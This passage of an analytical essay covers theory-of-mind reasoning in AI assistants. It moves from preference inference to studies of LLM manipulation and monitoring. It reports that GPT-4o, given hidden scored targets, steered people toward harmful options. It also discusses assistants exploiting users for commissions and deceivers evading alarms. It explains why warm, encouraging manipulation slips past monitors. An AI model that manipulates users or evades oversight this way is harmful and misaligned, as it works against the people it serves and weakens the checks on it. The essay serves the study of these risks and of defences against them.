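U(pedagogic human, pedagogic robot) ≥ U(pedagogic human, literal robot) ≥ U(literal human, literal robot) ≥ U(literal human, pedagogic robot)

The first step holds because the pedagogic robot is the best response to a pedagogic human. The second holds because a pedagogic human does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal human does. The third holds because the literal robot is the best response to a literal human. So a robot that takes a pedagogic human literally does at least as well as one that treats a literal human as pedagogic.

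The literal robot therefore has the better worst case, but not necessarily the better average. Suppose the four payoffs, in the order above, are 10, 6, 5 and 4. If half of all users teach, the literal robot averages 5.5 and the pedagogic robot 7. The literal robot has the higher average only if fewer than one user in five teaches. The theorem also doesn't cover an assistant whose owner profits from something the user doesn't want.

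Milli and Dragan then tested the robots on data from an earlier experiment with 60 people. Participants steered across a grid to a goal worth 10 points. Each of the three tile colours was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty, so the robots had eight possible combinations to choose from. Some participants earned points only for their own route. Others knew that a learner would study their route before crossing a different grid, and that they would also earn the learner's points. These teachers tended to visit several safe colours and to walk in loops over safe tiles.

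The pedagogic robot did worse with people who were just acting than the literal robot did with people who were teaching, as the theorem predicts. Surprisingly, it also did slightly worse than the literal robot with the teachers, though not significantly. It had done much better than the literal robot with simulated teachers, so the real ones must have taught differently from the model. The literal model described 30 per cent of them better than the pedagogic one. When Milli and Dragan simulated such a mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90 per cent, while the literal robot's hardly changed. But the pedagogic robot was still more accurate in that simulation, so people must also have differed from the model in ways that nobody has identified.

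A more accurate model of people didn't help the pedagogic robot, and an example adapted from Milli and Dragan shows that it can even do harm. Suppose three users want a short answer and six want a long one. Of the three, two write "briefly" and one doesn't mention length. Of the six, four write "in detail" and two don't mention length. One model of users has the correct proportions for each group. A second model wrongly puts the share of long-answer users who don't mention length at two thirds instead of one third. Both models start with equal odds for the two wishes. When a user doesn't mention length, the accurate model assigns each wish a probability of one half, while the inaccurate one assigns the long answer two thirds, which is the true share.

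The example works because both models start from the false belief that as many users want short answers as long ones. With the right starting belief, the accurate model would also arrive at two thirds. An assistant can therefore get better at predicting what people write and still misjudge them if it is wrong about what people usually want.

Milli and Dragan suggest making robots easier to teach instead of making them reason more deeply about their teachers. This is an argument against adaptive mentalising in an assistant. Dana can learn how to phrase her requests if the assistant always reads her at order 1, but she may never find out what works if it keeps changing its order while she is adjusting to it.

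### Behaviour does not separate wishes from mistakes

Even if the assistant knew how deeply a person reasons, it would still have to work out which of her actions are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that it cannot do this from her behaviour alone. They treat behaviour as the result of preferences and a "planner", the process, including any biases, that turns preferences into actions.

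Suppose Omar presses the snooze button every morning and arrives late for work. All of these explanations fit:

| What Omar wants | How he turns it into action |
|---|---|
| Sleep, more than he wants to be on time | He plans well |
| To be on time, more than he wants sleep | He gives in to tiredness every morning |
| Nothing | He follows a fixed routine whatever he wants |
| To do exactly what he is doing at each moment | He takes whatever pays most at once |
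| The opposite of what he wants in the first row | He always picks the option that suits him least |

Each explanation can predict his behaviour perfectly in every situation, so watching him for longer won't help. Armstrong and Mindermann also borrow a result showing that if an assistant can't rule out any set of preferences, then whatever it does, some possible preferences would make the loss at least half the worst possible loss.

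Choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when several fit, doesn't work here either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the preferences and the planner together. Any such program can reproduce Omar's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. The third and fourth explanations add almost nothing to that minimum, and the fifth is only two minus signs longer than the first.

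A sensible account of Omar is probably longer, because it has to specify which of his actions are mistakes and how large each mistake is. People's biases are intricate. In one experiment, irrelevant digits influenced what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that their results about the simple explanations hold in any reasonable programming language, but they only conjecture that sensible explanations are longer.

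They conclude that an assistant needs "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about what people want or how they err that it can't learn by observation. People must share many of these, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational. Some are easy to accept, such as the assumption that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want, which rules out the last explanation of Omar. But that leaves the first two, and an assistant that controls his alarm has to choose between them. It could ask him, but his answer is also behaviour, and the assistant would have to assume that he is honest and knows what he wants. The order of reasoning that an assistant attributes to someone is also a normative assumption.

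Both results predate today's assistants. One early follow-up, which Armstrong and Mindermann describe as promising, first assumes that people are rational apart from some noise, and then adapts to their systematic errors. Developers of language models instead mostly learn preferences by asking people to compare two answers and training a reward model to predict which one they will choose.

Suppose a rater prefers a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one. A reward model trained on such choices learns to reward confidence. A system that treated her choice as evidence about her mind might infer that she wanted the truth and mistook the confident answer for it. But her choice could equally mean that she likes confidence. Telling her the facts and letting her choose again would help separate these explanations, if we assume that people's choices reveal more about what they want when they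 are better informed.

### Does understanding people make AI more manipulative?

In the simulations, the buyer who hid her tastes and the sender who posed as random both profited by reasoning one order deeper than the other player. An assistant could have the same advantage over a user who treats it as a search engine. If hotels paid the assistant's owner a commission, the assistant could use what it knows about Dana to make her doubt that she will catch her train. Alon also cites evidence that children start to deceive others after training in theory of mind.

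*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily an AI system can steer people. In the experiment, 233 people discussed hypothetical decisions with GPT-4o, a language model from 2024. Some chose products, such as a fitness tracker, and others chose how to handle emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated all four before and after a conversation of at least ten turns.

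The neutral version of the assistant had instructions to help. The manipulative version had a hidden target and a scoring system that gave it 100 points for steering the user to one harmful option, 50 for another and nothing for the good one. A third version also had a list of psychological tactics. The table shows how often people changed their choice.

| Change after the conversation | Neutral | Manipulative | Manipulative, with tactics |
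|---|---|---|---|
| Products: to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Products: towards the good option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional problems: to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: towards the good option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

Most participants still found the manipulative assistants helpful. In the product decisions, 13 per cent of those who talked to the manipulative version without the tactics mentioned a possible hidden motive, compared with 29 per cent for the version with the tactics.

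These results don't show that mentalising caused the harm. Both manipulative versions of the assistant had instructions to reason about the user's beliefs, desires, intentions and emotions before replying, so there was no manipulative version without those instructions to compare them with. All three versions, including the neutral one, also received the user's personality scores. The experiment shows what a hidden aim and an instruction to mentalise can do together. To separate their effects, researchers would need four groups: one with both, one with only the hidden aim, one with only the instruction, and one with neither.

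Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, come closer to isolating the cause. In their game, a persuader tries to make a target choose one of three policy proposals by revealing facts about them. Suppose the persuader wants proposal A. Based on what the target knows, C scores 1 and A and B score 0. The target doesn't know that A has one benefit, C has one drawback and B has two benefits, each worth a point. If the persuader reveals only the facts about A and C, the target prefers A. If he reveals everything, the target prefers B. To choose which facts to reveal, he has to know what the target already knows and values.

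The persuader could see the target's knowledge and values in one version, but had to discover them by asking in the other. The first targets were bots that changed their choice only in response to relevant facts. OpenAI's o3 did very well when it could see this information, but no better than chance when it had to ask. Human persuaders did moderately well in both versions. People then replaced the bots as targets, first playing an assigned role and later acting on their own views. Against people, o3 was more persuasive than the human persuaders, significantly so when it could see the target's state of mind.

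Moore and colleagues conclude that a model can persuade people without planning around their mental states, for example through rhetoric. Sabour and colleagues' result is compatible with this. The extra tactics added little, so a fluent model may have persuaded people without much insight into them. But the bot experiment shows that o3 could use a description of someone's mind even though it couldn't obtain one itself. An assistant that remembers months of conversations with a user may already have such a description. And o3 dates from April 2025, so newer models may be better at obtaining one themselves. GPT-5, for instance, has since adapted well to opponents in rock-paper-scissors.

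Larger studies of manipulation don't necessarily answer the causal question either. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) covers nine experiments on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. It measures how often a model uses manipulative cues, and how much people's beliefs or behaviour change compared with those of people who only read information cards. Measuring the two separately is useful because a model can use manipulative cues without changing what people believe or do. But neither measure shows whether the model worked out what anyone believed.

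### Would better mentalising favour the defence?

Theory of mind could help both manipulators and those defending against them, but there is a case that defenders gain more. A manipulator has to keep up a deception and adapt it to each reply, while a defender only has to recognise the pattern and stop engaging. AI agents that deal with strangers on people's behalf need this ability to cooperate with honest partners and resist the rest, even if an attacker keeps trying within the same conversation. An assistant with good theory of mind might warn Omar that a new online friend is building his trust before asking for money.

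So far this is a conjecture, and some of the evidence counts against it. In Sarkadi's simulated arms race, investigators won only if they reasoned one level deeper than the deceivers, which makes defence the more demanding task. The deceptive sender in the ultimatum game anticipated the receiver's alarm and adjusted its offers to avoid triggering it while this was profitable. Alon and colleagues also cite work by Piazza and others, in which deceivers did well by exploiting their victims' biases and predictable play, even though the victims had theory of mind. Defenders also have to judge everyone they meet, most of whom are harmless, while attackers can choose their targets and try again after a failure.

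Who gets the ability first may matter as much as whether attack or defense is harder. A company that sells through an assistant can pay for a deeper model of its customers, while a customer may have nothing comparable. A fair test would therefore have to improve attackers and defenders equally, and measure both how many attacks succeed and how much honest partners lose when they are wrongly suspected.

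### Where would good aims come from?

Alon hopes that agents that regulate how deeply they reason about others will reduce alignment problems between people and AI. This could prevent misunderstandings, but it wouldn't stop an assistant that understands its user from working against her. For example, an assistant could judge exactly how deeply Dana reasons and still book the hotel that pays the highest commission.

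*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, presented in 2026) proposes an aim as well as a way to save effort. The aim comes from contractualism, the view in moral philosophy that we should follow the agreements people would reach under fair conditions. Such an agreement must benefit everyone who joins it and involve no deception, manipulation or coercion, which excludes the commission scheme by definition.

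Working out the ideal agreement for every decision would take far too long. Levine and colleagues therefore want AI systems to choose among cheaper approximations:

- letting the affected people negotiate
- simulating the negotiation with a model of each person
- asking what would happen if everyone acted in the same way
- applying a rule or precedent from an earlier agreement.

Negotiation comes closest to the ideal and takes the most effort, while a stored rule takes the least and is the least accurate. The system picks the method m that maximises

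E[Δu₁ · Δu₂ · … · Δu_N − C]

Here Δu₁ to Δu_N are the benefits to the N people from the arrangement the method produces, compared with no agreement, and C is the cost of using the method. Multiplying the benefits favours arrangements that leave nobody with very little.

Suppose Dana and Omar share a car. Using it on alternate days is a simple rule that benefits each of them by 4, a product of 16. Simulating a negotiation counts as a loss of 2 on the same scale. It might show that Dana needs the car in the mornings and Omar in the evenings. Sharing it that way would benefit them by 6 and 5, a product of 30. Otherwise the simulation would arrive at the same alternate-day rule. The better arrangement raises the product by 14, so the simulation is worth running if the chance of finding that arrangement is above 2/14, or about 14 per cent.

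But the answer depends on the units. If the assistant halves the units for everything, the two products quadruple to 64 and 120 while the cost only doubles to 4. The simulation is now worth running at any chance above 7 per cent, although nothing about the car has changed. With more people, halving the units increases the product even more. Levine and colleagues offer the formula as one possible version of their idea, and a designer could avoid the problem by putting the benefits and the cost on a common scale.

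Levine and colleagues found in a test that a simple prompt could encourage a language model to choose a method that suited the case. This resembles adaptive mentalising, because the system models other minds in detail only when the detail is worth the effort. When a simulated negotiation includes nested reasoning about what each person expects of the others, the system also has to choose how many levels deep to reason.

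The proposal openly relies on a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann consider unavoidable. But it doesn't remove the difficulty they found, because the system still has to estimate how much each person would benefit. If it mistakes Omar's habits for his wishes, it will negotiate for things he doesn't want. A system with its own interests could also bias the simulation in its favor, and the people it claims to represent would struggle to notice. Real negotiation avoids both problems better, at least when the stakes justify the effort.

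### Checking what a model writes

Alon and colleagues suggest adapting the alarm from their ℵ-IPOMDP to language models as another safeguard. A monitor would compare a model's output with the output expected in that context. A mismatch could reveal that someone was using the model to manipulate people. The operator could then block that user, and the threat of being blocked might deter other users.

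In the ultimatum game, the receiver could simulate what each type of sender would do because there were only a few types and 11 possible offers. A conversation has no such short list of possible moves or types of speaker. Manipulation can also look normal. Sabour and colleagues' manipulative assistant most often associated the harmful option with pleasant feelings, as in "Just think how happy you'll be with this". It did this in 30 per cent of its replies about products and 46 per cent of those about emotional problems. It fabricated information, which is easier to check, in less than 4 per cent of its replies. A monitor built to treat warmth and encouragement as normal would miss most of this manipulation.

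The threat of being blocked deters only someone who foresees it and cares about it. It could discourage a fraudster who needs the account, though he might open another. If the model itself is pursuing a hidden aim, blocking the user punishes the victim, so the monitor would have to stop the model's reply or warn the user about it instead.

A monitor for manipulation would flag mostly honest people, because they are the great majority. Suppose one conversation in a thousand involves manipulation, and the monitor catches 90 per cent of these while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the rest. In a million conversations, it would catch 900 manipulators and flag 9,990 honest users, or about 11 for every manipulator. The alarm in the ultimatum game had a false-alarm rate far higher than 1 per cent. Innocent users with unusual requests, such as a novelist who needs a convincing swindler, would be especially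 likely to trigger the monitor. Asking these users what they are trying to do would harm them much less than blocking them, although a practised manipulator would have an answer ready.
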